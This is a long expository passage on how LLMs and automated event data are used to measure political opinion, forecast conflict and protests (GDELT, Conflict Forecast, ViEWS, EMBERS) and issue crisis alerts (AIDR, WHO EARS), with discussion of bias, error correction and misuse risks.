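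Parties whose speeches were harder to predict also got worse translations. Lerner and Yvon did not test labelling, and a text can be hard to predict because it is unusual, not because the model is biased against it. Still, an agency that translates posts before scoring them would probably make more errors on posts that sound like the radical right.

Such errors can distort a study's findings. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop* (2026) used four LLM set-ups to find anti-immigrant comments on German parties' TikTok videos. All four gave the centre-right CDU/CSU a higher rate (25% to 38%) than the far-right AfD (22% to 30%). Human labels on 5,000 of the comments showed roughly the same rate for every party, between 19% and 26%. The CDU/CSU's videos often concerned migration, so the models may have misclassified comments about migration as anti-immigrant. Comparing the models with one another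 would not have revealed the error, because all four ranked the CDU/CSU above the AfD.

An operator can also introduce a lean by accident. Instructions to an LLM often begin by giving it a role, and Iakovlev's prompt opens by telling the model that it is a political scientist. In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) tested political roles by asking eight open models whether the sentiment towards each of 30 topics, including multiculturalism and voter photo ID, was positive or negative. The models answered with no role, as a centrist, and as people of the libertarian or authoritarian left or right. Accuracy fell by 9 to 12 percentage points under the ideological roles and by less than 3 under the centrist one. Left-wing and right-wing roles reduced accuracy by about the same amount. Thirty topics are too few to show which role reduces it most, but the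 overall drop is more reliable because nearly every model had one.

### Errors that fall on some groups more than others

A classifier trained on hand-labeled text learns the coders' mistakes, so if they misread a dialect as rude, it will too. Sap and colleagues raised this problem in 2019 for hate-speech detection on tweets in African American English. Researchers have since found that error rates vary with the group a post is about as well as with its author's dialect.

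Debevc and colleagues measured these errors for ten target groups with AUC, the probability that a model scores a random hateful post higher than a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5. The average across the eight models was 0.69 for posts about LGBTQ+ people and 0.67 for Christians, but 0.58 for Black people and 0.57 for women. Every model did best on posts about LGBTQ+ people or Christians and worst on posts about Black people or women. Larger models did better overall but did not close the gap.

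On a test set where half of all posts were hateful, the largest Gemma 3 model caught 96% of the hateful posts about LGBTQ+ people, but 41% of the posts it flagged were harmless. Reclaimed slurs, insults that members of a group now use about themselves, are an obvious possible cause, but the figures do not show how many of the false alarms they caused.

*Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (2025) compared three LLMs with human coders from different demographic groups on four tasks, with more reassuring results. The models did not consistently agree more with any one group, and they disagreed with people mostly on texts where people disagreed with each other. But a model could agree equally with all groups of coders and still misread posts in a dialect that few coders speak.

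Similar problems affect languages with little training data. Zaghouani (2026), in *Cultural Adaptation in Large Language Models for Political Discourse*, argues that models trained mainly on English carry political ideas from English into other languages. The Wolof word *demokaraasi*, for example, stresses solidarity and collective security more than a choice between candidates, according to fieldwork in Senegal. The Arabic *shura*, or consultation, carries a religious authority that "deliberation" lacks. A stance classifier could translate both words adequately and still misjudge the writer's position. Zaghouani also cites work on Arabic dialects showing that label categories designed for one political culture do not transfer reliably to another.

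Zaghouani did no tests, and some of Iakovlev's results suggest the opposite. Gemma 4 found a larger share of mentions in Hungarian than in English, and the method worked better on the original Hungarian than on machine translations. But Hungarian has a large written record, and speeches in parliament are formal. Social media posts in isiZulu, or in the minority languages that Chinese systems monitor, are harder cases.

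Sarcasm makes text harder to classify in every language. In the Turkish test, trained classifiers caught most plainly worded hate but well under half of sarcastic hate. The amount of sarcasm can change from month to month, so these misses can distort a chart of opinion over time.

### When the error rate moves

Suppose that 30% of posts about a policy are truly negative. The software catches 80% of them (its recall) and wrongly flags 15% of the other posts (its false-positive rate). Out of 100 posts, it correctly flags 24 of the 30 negative ones and wrongly flags 10.5 of the other 70, so the chart shows 34.5%. In general, if $\pi$ is the true share, $r$ the recall and $f$ the false-positive rate, the measured share $q$ is

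$$q = r\pi + f(1-\pi).$$

If $r$ and $f$ stay the same, the chart is too high but still rises and falls with opinion. Each one-point change in the true share moves the chart by $r - f$, or 0.65 of a point.

Now suppose that critics of the policy turn sarcastic and recall falls to 60%. The software catches 18 of the 30 negative posts and still wrongly flags 10.5 of the others, so the chart shows 28.5% of posts as negative. That is six points lower than before, although nobody has changed their mind. A minister might well conclude that a publicity campaign had worked.

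Uneven errors can make groups with identical opinions look different. If 30% of each group's posts are negative and the software catches 80% of those in both groups, but wrongly flags 30% of the other posts in a dialect and 15% in the standard language, the same formula gives 45% negative for the dialect group and 34.5% for the standard-language group.

An analyst who knows the error rates can solve the formula for the true share:

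$$\pi = \frac{q-f}{r-f}$$

For the first chart this gives (0.345 − 0.15) / (0.80 − 0.15) = 0.30, which is right. But the error rates must be current. An analyst who applies the old recall of 80% to the later chart gets (0.285 − 0.15) / 0.65, or 20.8%, which is much further from the truth than the uncorrected 28.5%. Correcting with error rates measured only once, when the system was new, can be worse than not correcting at all.

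### Same texts, different conclusions

Different models can also classify the same political text differently. Chandra, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *An evaluation of LLMs for political bias in Western media*, collected about 22,000 BBC and *Guardian* articles from 2020 to 2024 that mentioned the countries or parties involved in the Russia–Ukraine and Israel–Hamas wars. They used three models to label each article left, right or centre. The labels from DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, leaned steadily left, while those from Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and a BERT classifier were closer to the centre.

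This may reflect the politics of the models, but the design allows other explanations. The prompt for Gemini and DeepSeek did not define left, right or centre, so each model applied its own definitions. BERT could process only short passages, so it labelled each article by a majority vote over its pieces. Some researchers choose a model by where it was made, and *Mapping Election Toxicity on Social Media across Issue, Ideology, and Psychosocial Dimensions* (2026) used an American model to label ideology in election posts on that basis. This is a sensible precaution, but it does not show that the labels are correct.

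Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often the choice of model and instructions leads to a wrong conclusion. They took 37 labelling tasks from 21 published datasets and wrote 2,361 hypotheses that a researcher might test, such as whether Conservative manifestos take more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. They had 18 LLMs produce 13 million labels under varied instructions, then checked whether each hypothesis came out the same way as with human labels.

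The best models led to a wrong conclusion about 31% of the time and the smallest about 50%. The most common error was missing an effect that the human labels showed. The risk of a wrong conclusion was about 5% for detecting humour and over 65% for classifying ideology with some models, so political work is among the most affected.

A dishonest researcher could easily get a false result by choosing which model and prompt wording to use. With only a few rewordings of the prompt, Baumann and colleagues could produce a false effect for 94% of the hypotheses where none existed, and could reverse the direction of 68% of the real effects. Readers of the finished study could not tell, because each combination of model and prompt looks reasonable by itself. Baumann and colleagues call this LLM hacking, after "p-hacking", the practice of rerunning an analysis until it gives a significant result.

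Prompt design explained less than 1% of the variation in risk, so no style of prompt was reliably safer, even though one rewording could reverse a result. A model's accuracy on the labelling task explained only 8% of the variation.

Some of these errors are less serious than they sound, because Baumann and colleagues counted a conclusion as wrong if it fell on the other side of the usual threshold for statistical significance, even if the difference was trivial. The risk of a wrong conclusion was nearly 70% for results close to the threshold and lower for large effects. It fell as models improved, so newer models should do better.

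Large effects seem to hold when the model changes. Dutta, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric rhetorical strategies drive partisanship in television news*, used GPT-4o to score US television news from 0 (strongly liberal) to 100 (strongly conservative), and its scores agreed closely with those of human raters. More than 90% of Fox News episodes leaned conservative, while about 55% of MSNBC episodes and 30% of CNN episodes leaned liberal. Four other LLMs with different political leanings showed the same pattern on a random subset.

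Models disagree about small effects, and the changes in a daily opinion chart are usually small. *Does Topic Sentiment Cause Perceived Ideology* (2026) tested whether the sentiment of political news articles is linked to the ideology that readers perceive in them. On strongly partisan topics, human labels and every model showed a link in the same direction. On election coverage, GPT and Llama models without fine-tuning showed a small but significant link, but human labels and a fine-tuned GPT model did not.

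### Correcting with a hand-labelled sample

The remedy is to have people label a random sample of the same posts. Suppose the software has labelled every post and people then label $n$ of them, chosen at random. Let $m_i$ be 1 if the software called post $i$ negative and 0 if not, and let $h_i$ be the human label in the same form. The corrected share is

$$\hat{\pi} = q + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(h_i - m_i).$$

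In the sarcastic month, a typical sample of 1,000 posts contains 300 negative ones. The software misses 120 of these and wrongly flags 105 of the other 700, so it counts 15 too few. Adding those 1.5 points to the software's 28.5% gives 30%. The analyst can make this correction without knowing that sarcasm caused the undercount.

Egami and colleagues generalised this in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (2023), so that it also works when researchers want to relate opinions to age, party or anything else. Their method replaces the software's label for each post with

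$$m_i + \frac{R_i}{p_i}(h_i - m_i),$$

where $R_i$ is 1 if a person labelled the post and 0 if not, and $p_i$ is the probability that the post was chosen for hand-labelling. The researcher sets that probability, so the correction does not depend on any assumption about why the software errs. Averaged over all the posts, the new labels give the simple formula above. In tests on 18 tasks with LLM labels, the method produced little bias, and its margins of error contained the true value about as often as they should.

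Even with the correction, the software is not always worth using. If it has 60% recall and a 15% false positive rate, an estimate corrected with 1,000 hand labels has a margin of error of about 2.9 percentage points, compared with about 2.8 for the hand labels alone. With 95% recall and a 3% false positive rate, the margin falls to about 1.2 points, about the same as from hand-labelling nearly 6,000 posts.

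Baumann and colleagues found much the same in their hypothesis tests. When there was no real effect, tests using 100 human labels alone found one about 10% of the time, compared with 30% to 40% for tests that mixed human and LLM labels without correction. Corrections such as Egami's reduced false effects to the expected rate, but the tests then missed up to 60 percentage points more of the real effects. Baumann and colleagues also reviewed 93 papers on labelling with LLMs. Of these, 85 recommended the practice, and 48 of those 85 disregarded validation.

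A monitoring system has to be checked for as long as it runs. A sample from January cannot correct a chart for March if people have started writing differently, and a comparison between groups needs enough labels from each group. Mohammad and colleagues could leave out the tweets on which their judges disagreed, but an agency must keep such difficult posts in its correction sample because its software labels them too.

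## Forecasting armed conflict and unrest from the news

Forecasting wars and protests from the news requires software that reads a text as a person would, which a hand-labelled sample can check. It also requires that the events happened roughly as the software recorded them, and that this month's news contains some sign of next month's violence. Governments have paid for systems that depend on these last two conditions. The defence company Lockheed Martin maintained one of them, the International Crisis Early Warning System (ICEWS). According to Predictive Heuristics' *GDELT and ICEWS, a short comparison* (2013), it was meant to help US policy analysts predict crises that the United States might have to respond to.

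### How GDELT records events

The most widely used public source of event records is GDELT, the Global Database of Events, Language and Tone. It collects news from around the world every 15 minutes and has records going back to 1979. It added about 63 million records a year from 2015 to 2024, according to *Research on the Development and Application of the GDELT Event Database* (2025), a study from China's National University of Defense Technology.

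GDELT's software searches each sentence for a subject, a verb and an object. Wang, Kennedy and colleagues (2016, *Science*) give the example of a sentence in which John Kerry, then US secretary of state, complains about Russia's support for Syria's president. This would be recorded as the US government disapproving of the Russian government. Each type of event also has a fixed Goldstein score, from −10 to 10, for its likely effect on a country's stability. The UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS) points out that a protest gets the same score whether 10 or 10,000 people attend.

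GDELT also scores the tone of each article with word lists:

$$\text{tone} = 100\cdot\frac{\text{positive words}-\text{negative words}}{\text{all words}}$$

A 500-word article with 10 positive and 25 negative words scores −3. The score measures the article's wording, so a state newspaper's cheerful account of a crackdown could score above zero.

GDELT has not released its software, so outsiders cannot rerun the process or trace how it produced a record they doubt. Klimin (2026), in *Agreement Between Reconstructed and Native GDELT GKG Records*, rebuilt part of the software from the public documentation and ran it on 193,550 English articles. The rebuilt tone scores differed from GDELT's by 1.79 points on average, a large gap when most articles score between −10 and 10. For numbers reported in an article, such as a death toll, together with what they counted and where, agreement was only 0.07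 on the F1 scale from 0 to 1. These differences may come from errors in GDELT, errors in the rebuilt software, or changes publishers made to their pages.

### Duplicates, false protests and missing places

Wang and colleagues tested whether GDELT's protest records described real protests. They took the 344,481 records up to July 2014 that had a working link, removed duplicates and stories about other subjects or dates, and used a classifier to separate real protests from the rest. They found that 21% of the links led to a story about a real protest. The word "protest" caused some of the errors. David Lazer, one of the researchers, told Thea Singer of Northeastern University that the word can refer to a candidate "protesting" a rival's comments.

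ICEWS did better, with about 80% of its filtered records describing protests, though it also contained duplicates. The two systems' daily protest counts across Latin America agreed poorly, with an average correlation of 0.317, and GDELT's correlation with a list that human analysts had compiled was 0.222. Agreement improved for weekly or monthly totals and for big surges, such as the Venezuelan protests of early 2014. An analyst can therefore trust these counts more for a wave of unrest than for a single day.

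The 2025 study found that GDELT still had both problems. Three researchers checked 1,200 records from 2021 against the original articles. They judged about 55% of the entries for participants and event type to be correct, even though they accepted incomplete ones. In a sample of US events, up to 20% of the records were duplicates.

Coverage is also uneven. Ten countries account for 51.7% of GDELT's events, including Israel and Australia, despite their small populations. Political Violence at a Glance's *Raining on the Parade* (2014) warned that the database drew mostly on US and British sources. GDELT has since added many more, including sources in other languages, but more coverage can also raise event counts. *Irregular Leadership Changes in 2014* (2014) found that the number of GDELT events grew exponentially along with the number of stories, so a chart of raw counts would make the world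 look increasingly turbulent.

The GDELT Project's *Mapping Global Protest Trends 1979-2019 Through One Billion News Articles* charts the share of news coverage that mentions a protest. The project defends this measure by arguing that a protest of 1,000 people with few press mentions probably matters less to society than a smaller one with heavy coverage. That is reasonable where the press is free, but where it is censored, newspapers may leave out the largest protests.

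Human coders depend on the same reports. *Assessing Reporting Delays in ACLED Conflict Event Data* (2026) describes biases towards events with many deaths and against remote or insecure places, where event locations are also less certain. It notes that researchers still judge machine-coded data mainly against human-coded data, which share some of these gaps.

### The Geopolitical Risk Index

Economists often want a single measure of how dangerous the world looks, and the best-known one comes from *Measuring Geopolitical Risk* (Caldara and Iacoviello, 2022). Software searches ten newspapers for articles that combine certain words about war, terrorism or tension with words about threats or hostile acts, without coding the events they describe. The index rises with the number of these articles. It goes back to 1985, and a version based on three newspapers goes back to 1900. Separate indexes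 track the language of threats and of acts, so that readers can distinguish fear of a war from its outbreak.

The index rises sharply around both world wars, the Cuban Missile Crisis and the attacks of 11 September 2001. Investment and employment tend to fall after it rises, which is why economists use it. But it measures what newspapers print and does not forecast wars.

A known weakness of counting words is that an article on the anniversary of a war can contain the same words as one about a new invasion. *AI-GPR Index* (Iacoviello and Tong, 2026) replaced most of the counting with an LLM. GPT-4o-mini reads each article that passes a broad keyword filter and scores it from 0 to 1 for geopolitical risk. The collection covers 5 million articles since 1960 from the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the *Chicago Tribune*. The LLM also records which country acted and which responded,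 so the index can show, for example, how much of the risk involves Russia acting against Ukraine.

Hindsight could be a problem for anyone who uses an LLM's scores of past articles to test forecasts. GPT-4o-mini was trained on text written long after the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, so its scores for articles from the crisis may reflect the outcome, which forecasters at the time could not have known.

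### Conflict Forecast, step by step

The economists Hannes Mueller and Christopher Rauh and their colleagues run Conflict Forecast, a public website that estimates the risk of violence in more than 170 countries. *Introducing a global dataset on conflict forecasts and news topics* (Mueller, Rauh and Seimon, 2024) explains how it works.

The system first takes a record of past violence from the Uppsala Conflict Data Program, whose human coders count deaths in organised violence, and assigns every country a total for each month. It then gathers more than 5 million news articles published since 1989, about 70% of them from the BBC's service for monitoring foreign media. An article generally qualifies if its headline or opening paragraph names a country or its capital.

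A topic model then reduces the articles to 15 topics. It finds the topics itself by grouping words that tend to occur together, such as "economy", "inflation" and "investment", and estimates how much of each article belongs to each topic. Averaging these shares over a country's articles gives its news profile for the month, perhaps 12% economics and 9% military conflict.

To smooth out noisy months, the system mixes each month's profile with earlier ones, giving them less weight as they age. If $x_t$ is a topic's share of the news in month $t$ and $w_t$ is the amount of news that month, the smoothed share in month $T$ is

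$$X_T = \frac{\sum_{t\le T} 0.8^{\,T-t}\, w_t\, x_t}{\sum_{t\le T} 0.8^{\,T-t}\, w_t}.$$

Suppose the amount of news is steady and a topic has long made up 10% of it. If the topic's share jumps to 40% and stays there, the smoothed share rises to 16% in the first month and about 21% in the second.

The smoothed topics and the record of violence go into a random forest, a model that averages the results of many decision trees. Each tree estimates the risk from a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether anyone has died in fighting recently and whether the share of conflict news is high. The site publishes the chance of any violence, and of more serious armed conflict, over the next 3 and 12 months, along with a forecast of deaths per head. It also gives 12-month risks for squares of land about 55 kilometres across.

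The team updates the topics and forecasts every month. To test the method, it trains the model only on data available up to a given month, then compares the forecast with what followed. This keeps hindsight out of the test, provided the records of violence have not changed since.

The forecasts cover violence within countries, not invasions, so a country about to be attacked by its neighbour could have a low score. Censorship can also weaken the forecasts by keeping early signs of trouble out of the press. Mueller and colleagues answer that their earlier tests showed no obvious failure in predicting outbreaks after long periods of peace.

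### The hard problem

Armed conflict mostly breaks out in places that have recently had it. Mueller and Rauh (2021), in *The Hard Problem of Prediction for Conflict Prevention*, counted 2,112 outbreaks, defining an outbreak as a month with at least one death from armed conflict after a month with none. Nearly 90% came within two years of the previous violence. The chance of an outbreak is close to 40% immediately after fighting stops, 0.5% after two years of peace, and about 0.2% after ten.

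A forecaster can therefore look impressive by naming countries that have recently been at war, but foreign ministries already know which countries those are. A warning about a country with a long record of peace would be much more useful. Mueller and Rauh call this the hard problem. The record of violence in those countries contains almost no information, since it is zero everywhere.

News text helps predict outbreaks because it changes even when there is no violence. The decision trees in the trained forest tend to use past violence first, which separates out countries with recent violence, and use news topics more often further down. Many of the useful topics are unrelated to fighting. A larger share of news about trade, business and economics is associated with lower risk, and a fall in that share can come before an outbreak. By contrast, the prices of 60 commodities, which economists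 have linked to the causes of conflict, predicted outbreaks poorly.

*Reading Between the Lines* (Mueller and Rauh, 2018) also found that changes in a country's own news topics help predict when conflict will occur, especially in previously peaceful countries. For wars between states, *Saving Human Lives* (2014) describes data since 1902 in which conflict-related news increases well before fighting begins.

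But as with threats in social media posts, a useful signal still produces mostly false alarms when the event is this rare. Mueller and Rauh argue that the alarms can be worth acting on anyway, because wars cost so much more than prevention. In a simplified version of their argument, a government should act when

$$p \cdot e \cdot C > I,$$

where $p$ is the risk of an outbreak, $e$ the chance that acting prevents it, $C$ the cost of the war and $I$ the cost of acting. With invented figures, a mediation effort that costs $100 million and has an even chance of preventing a $20 billion war is worthwhile at any risk above 1%. If the effort works only one time in ten, the risk has to be above 5%.

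The published version estimates that intervening before conflict starts would save over $1 trillion even if the interventions were relatively ineffective, and $13 trillion if they were effective. Both totals depend on assumptions about effectiveness. Nobody has good evidence on how often outside help prevents a war, so the totals are better read as an argument for testing prevention than as an estimate of what it would save.

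### Forecasting how many people will die

ViEWS, a research project led from Uppsala University and the Peace Research Institute Oslo, forecasts the number of deaths in armed conflict for each country and month. It also organises competitions to compare methods. *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge* (Hegre, Vesco and colleagues, 2024) describes a recent one.

Teams had to forecast a range of outcomes and the probability of each. A single figure can mislead. If a country has a 90% chance of no deaths and a 10% chance of 1,000, the average forecast is 100 deaths, an outcome nobody expects. A planner who reads only the average could prepare for a small conflict and overlook the risk of a large one.

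Simple benchmarks are hard to beat in conflict forecasting. Most countries have no conflict deaths in most months, and most wars continue from one month to the next, so a model that repeats last month's figure will usually be close. But it will miss every outbreak and every ceasefire. A good average score can hide these failures, which matter most, so a more complex model needs to beat the benchmark in the months when the level of violence changes.

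Developers usually test a model on a recent year of data that they have held back, according to Mittermaier's *The Role of Theory in Conflict Prediction* (2026). *Forecasting Densities of Fatalities from State-based Conflicts using Observed Markov Models* (2024), which describes one of the ViEWS entries, reports that the ViEWS teams submitted forecasts by the end of June 2024 for July 2024 to June 2025, so they could not know the outcomes. The organisers stored the forecasts until the deaths had been counted. Gayo-Avello's review of election forecasts found no such precaution in any of the tweet-based attempts.

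ViEWS combines information about countries, records of past violence and signals from the news, but *From Newswire to Nexus* (2025) reports that it still has difficulty predicting escalation, outbreaks and endings. The paper attributes part of this difficulty to methods like Mueller and Rauh's, which reduce millions of articles to the rise and fall of 15 to 25 topics. Two articles could have the same topics even if one reports that a rebel group is recruiting and the other that it has agreed to talks. The paper instead applies transformer networks, the kind of model behind LLMs, to numerical representations of each armed actor built from newswire text.

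LLMs could also produce better event records. A study by He and colleagues found that they outperformed an established dictionary-based coder. K-N-GDELT, which Kohlhepp proposed in December 2025 as a replacement for GDELT, uses LLMs alongside dictionaries. Klimin points out that the proposal includes no measurement of accuracy, so its claims of better extraction are still unsupported. A forecaster who switched to it would not know whether a sudden rise in recorded events reflected a real increase or the change in software.

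### EMBERS and protests in Latin America

Protests are far more common than outbreaks of war. Hundreds occur each month across Latin America, so a forecaster has many examples to learn from and many chances to be right. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, funded EMBERS, a system that forecast protests in ten countries from November 2012. Ramakrishnan, Butler and colleagues (2014) report in *'Beating the news' with EMBERS* that it sent out about 40 warnings a day without human review. Each warning gave a date, a city, the group expected to protest, the reason and a probability.

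Five models produced the warnings. The simplest in concept searched news, blogs, Twitter and Facebook for announcements, using phrases such as "plan to strike" in several languages. It kept only phrases with a future date in the same sentence, and only tweets with at least 20 retweets. Another model began with a few words such as "protest" and added words that appeared in the same tweets, and so detected Venezuelan anger over a shortage of toilet paper in 2014. A third combined hundreds of keywords with exchange rates, GDELT and ICEWS events, and the number of people using Tor, a network that hides its users' identity and location. The fourth tracked how topics spread between Twitter users, and the fifth extrapolated from past protests.

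The non-profit MITRE scored the warnings against a list of protests that its analysts compiled from newspapers. *EMBERS at 4 years* (Muthiah, Butler et al., 2016) reports the results alongside IARPA's targets.

| Measure | Month 12: target | Month 12: result | Month 24: target | Month 24: result | Month 36: target | Month 36: result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average lead time (days) | 1 | 3.89 | 3 | 7.54 | 7 | 9.76 |
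| Precision | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| Recall | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Quality of match (out of 4) | 3.0 | 2.57 | 3.25 | 3.1 | 3.5 | 3.4 |

These results are good, and an outside body scored them, but the measures are looser than they look. Lead time is measured to the day a newspaper reported the protest, which may be later than the day it happened. The quality score gives one point each for the date, place, group and type of event, and it missed its target every year, so a warning that counted as correct could still have the wrong city or group. On a stricter test, which counts only warnings that were right in every respect, EMBERS produced almost twice as many in 2013 as a model that projected the rate of past protests.

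Much of the lead time came from people announcing their plans. During Brazil's mass protests of June 2013, the model that reads announcements produced about 68% of the warnings. EMBERS forecast the later growth of those protests but missed their start, when a small rise in bus fares set off anger about corruption and policing. Muthiah and colleagues accept that spontaneous protests are harder to forecast, because software would have to identify which of many grievances is about to lead to protest.

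Some misses had small technical causes. In March 2015, when about a million Brazilians demanded the removal of President Dilma Rousseff, EMBERS underestimated the size of the protests. The team had recently changed the program that recognises dates, and its Portuguese rules, translated from the Spanish ones, did not work well enough. In Mexico, protesters chose 1 December 2014 because it was the anniversary of the president's inauguration, and used the hashtag #1Dmx, which EMBERS did not recognise as a date. EMBERS had forecast a nationwide event for that day but missed the individual cities and the scale.

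Social media was less useful for early warning than its reputation suggests. The average lead time fell by 55% when social media was the only source and rose by 30% when it was removed. But removing it cut recall by a third, so it was useful mainly for finding protests that the news did not announce.

### What follows a warning

Some US government analysts who used EMBERS asked for as many warnings as possible and sifted them by their usual methods. Others wanted only reliable warnings, so they could study questions such as whether disruption in oil markets leads to unrest. Muthiah and colleagues describe these uses in detail but mention no decision that followed from a warning. Other governments are interested too. Germany's foreign ministry funded the ViEWS competition, and Mueller and Rauh presented their work to the ministry.

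In *Catching the trigger*, the Dutch think tank HCSS makes the usual case for such forecasts, arguing that early action can greatly reduce the cost of responding later. This is difficult to prove in any one case, because if mediators respond to a warning and no war breaks out, the forecast looks like a false alarm. Researchers can get around this problem by comparing countries that had similar forecast risks but different policies. Mueller and colleagues used this method and report that power-sharing agreements reduced the occurrence of violence by 8% and its intensity by 18% on average. Their result does not show that any government adopted such an agreement because of a forecast.

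The same information can help a government stop a protest. The danger depends largely on how specific the warning is. A 12-month national risk estimate from Conflict Forecast can help an aid agency choose where to send staff but is of little use to a police chief. One EMBERS warning, for a violent protest in Caracas on 18 February 2014, included the reasons for the protest and a list of the main players, among them the opposition leader Leopoldo López. Police with that warning could close the protest site or detain the organisers the night before.

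Muthiah and colleagues acknowledge that both democratic and undemocratic governments could abuse such systems. They answer that governments can learn from protests which issues people care about enough to make sacrifices for, and that forecasts let them learn this sooner. If the government deals with the grievance in time, the organisers may cancel, which avoids lost working hours and reduces the danger to marchers and bystanders. But organisers may also cancel out of fear, and MITRE's list of protests would look the same in either case.

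Their more surprising answer about dictatorships is that a forecast of unrest might persuade some rulers to negotiate a way out. They argue that dictators often fall violently because nobody tells them what people really think. They point to negotiated transitions in eight Latin American countries, including Chile and Brazil. These transitions show that a dictatorship can give way peacefully, but they took place before systems like EMBERS existed, so they don't show that forecasts make this more likely. A ruler could also use a week's warning of a march to prevent it.

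Muthiah and colleagues look to transparent and accountable democratic institutions for safeguards and reject the idea of "outlawing science". This is a fair answer for the analysts in Washington who received the warnings, but it offers little protection to protesters in a country without those institutions, where the interior ministry could search the same public announcements for the date and place of a protest.

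## Crisis alerts for relief agencies and for police

EMBERS warned of protests about a week ahead, whereas an alert system looks for events that are already happening, or that somebody has just announced, and tries to reach its users within minutes. Relief agencies and police forces both use alert systems, which work in much the same way for each. Software collects posts as people publish them, discards nearly all of them and passes on the few that seem urgent. Both the definition of urgent and the response depend on the customer.

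### Volunteers and a classifier after an earthquake

On 24 September 2013, a magnitude 7.7 earthquake killed at least 300 people in south-west Pakistan. The next day, the UN's humanitarian office, OCHA, asked the Qatar Computing Research Institute (QCRI) for help with the thousands of tweets, photos and videos that people were posting, according to *How AI, Twitter and digital volunteers are transforming humanitarian disaster response* (Collins, 2013). QCRI tried out a new platform called AIDR (Artificial Intelligence for Disaster Response).

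Each disaster has its own place names and vocabulary, so a classifier trained on the last one tends to do badly on the next. People can classify the new posts correctly but not fast enough. *Engineering Crowdsourced Stream Processing Systems* (2013) describes AIDR, which combines volunteers with a classifier. The user enters keywords to collect tweets, then chooses or writes the categories, such as "needs" or "damage". Volunteers label a sample of the tweets during the disaster. A classifier learns from those labels, sorts the rest of the stream, and improves as the volunteers label more.

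In Pakistan the classifier had the simpler job of separating informative tweets from uninformative ones. QCRI's *AIDR* reports an AUC of 80%, where guessing would score 50%. That is good enough to put the more promising tweets at the top of a volunteer's queue, but it does not show whether the classifier could tell a request for water from a report of a collapsed bridge.

*Applications of Online Deep Learning for Crisis Response Using Social Media Information* (2016) reports that trained volunteers labelled about 9,000 tweets on AIDR during the emergency that followed the 2015 Nepal earthquake. The researchers later added about 3,000 labels from a crowdsourcing service. Although a keyword search had already selected the tweets, the two most common labels in the combined set were "other useful information" and "not related or irrelevant". Reports of a particular need or damaged building were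 less common.

Photographs need even more filtering. In the four days after the Albanian earthquake of November 2019, AIDR collected 9,241 images from Twitter and classified 907 of them as relevant, according to *Analyzing social media with crowdsourcing in Crowd4SDG* (2022).

*Twitter as a Lifeline* (2016) reports that OCHA used AIDR in several major disasters, including the Nepal earthquake and Typhoon Hagupit, which struck the Philippines in 2014. This does not show that help arrived sooner. To find out, researchers would have to compare what OCHA learned from tweets, and when, with what its staff and the local authorities already knew.

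### LLMs and disaster posts

LLMs could classify tweets in the first hours of a disaster, before volunteers have labelled any. *Edge-Deployable LLMs for Classification and Value-of-Information Ranking of Disaster-Related Tweets* (2026) tests models small enough to run on local equipment, which could be useful where an earthquake has cut the network. Each model receives the instructions written for human labellers and assigns every tweet to one of ten categories, including urgent needs, missing or found people, damage to infrastructure, and sympathy and support.

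The test compares the models with people one category at a time. This is the right comparison because the most urgent categories can be rare, and overall accuracy hides errors on rare categories.

Giving a model examples can also mislead it. *A Lightweight LLM Framework for Disaster Humanitarian Information Classification* (2026) describes a system that sorts posts into ten similar categories and looks up labelled posts that resemble each new one. The retrieved posts often described the same kind of disaster but belonged in a different category. For instance, a message from a family on a flooded roof could bring up examples about flooded roads, making the model more likely to file the message under damage.

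Rescue teams need to know where to go, so a post's category alone is not much use to them. *Extracting Disaster Impacts and Impact Related Locations in Social Media Posts* (2025) therefore uses LLMs to identify what happened and where. The account's location is a poor substitute because the place named in a post can be far from the person posting.

Scores on these tasks also depend on which categories the researchers use. CrisisBench, a common test, combines eight older datasets by merging similar labels and dropping records that don't fit. *Lightweight Machine Learning for Classifying Disaster-Related Social Media Posts* (2026) notes that a result on CrisisBench measures performance under that particular scheme. An agency that needs a distinction that was lost when the labels were merged would have to run its own test.

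### Listening for fear, questions and rumours

The World Health Organization (WHO) has run one system to monitor what people say about an epidemic and another to find outbreaks. WHO piloted the first, EARS (Early AI-supported Response with Social Listening), in 30 countries and nine languages during the COVID-19 pandemic. *Using Machine Learning Technology (Early Artificial Intelligence–Supported Response With Social Listening Platform)* (2023), by staff of WHO and the software's supplier, explains how it worked.

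EARS collected about 215 million posts between December 2020 and February 2022. Experts wrote a list of keywords for each of 41 categories. The software linked posts that used similar words and passed the categories along the links, so it could still correctly categorize a post that contained none of the keywords. About a third of the posts fitted a category, and the software discarded the rest. Some categories were medical, such as immunity and modes of transmission. Others, such as "pandemic fatigue", "stigma around the spread" and "civil unrest", were closer to measures of public mood.

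A separate classifier picked out posts that asked a real question, leaving out rhetorical ones, because a rise in questions can show health officials what they have failed to explain. EARS also raised an alert when a category grew quickly. It compared the number of posts in a week, $n$, with the average over four weeks, $\bar{n}$:

$$V = \frac{n-\bar{n}}{\bar{n}}$$

A value of at least 0.15 triggered the alert, so a category that averaged 2,000 posts a week would need 2,300. The average category produced about 27 alerts for the United Kingdom over the 15 months, counting men's and women's posts separately. Across all 41 categories, that is roughly 17 alerts a week for one country, and an analyst still had to read the posts to find out what had caused each one.

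The categories themselves were unreliable, especially outside English.

| Language | Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | EARS | 68% | 82% |
| English | Keyword search | 51% | 75% |
| Spanish | EARS | 45% | 65% |
| Spanish | Keyword search | 36% | 62% |

EARS beat a plain keyword search in both languages, but more than half of the Spanish posts it put in a category did not belong there, so a weekly rise of 15% could easily come from a change in the misfiled posts.

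EARS published only totals, and WHO's staff worked with anonymised data. The system's developers saw promise in mapping the networks through which misinformation spreads, including the users who amplify it. This would have turned a system for learning what worries people into one that identifies individuals, and the developers warned that it would have to be balanced against privacy.

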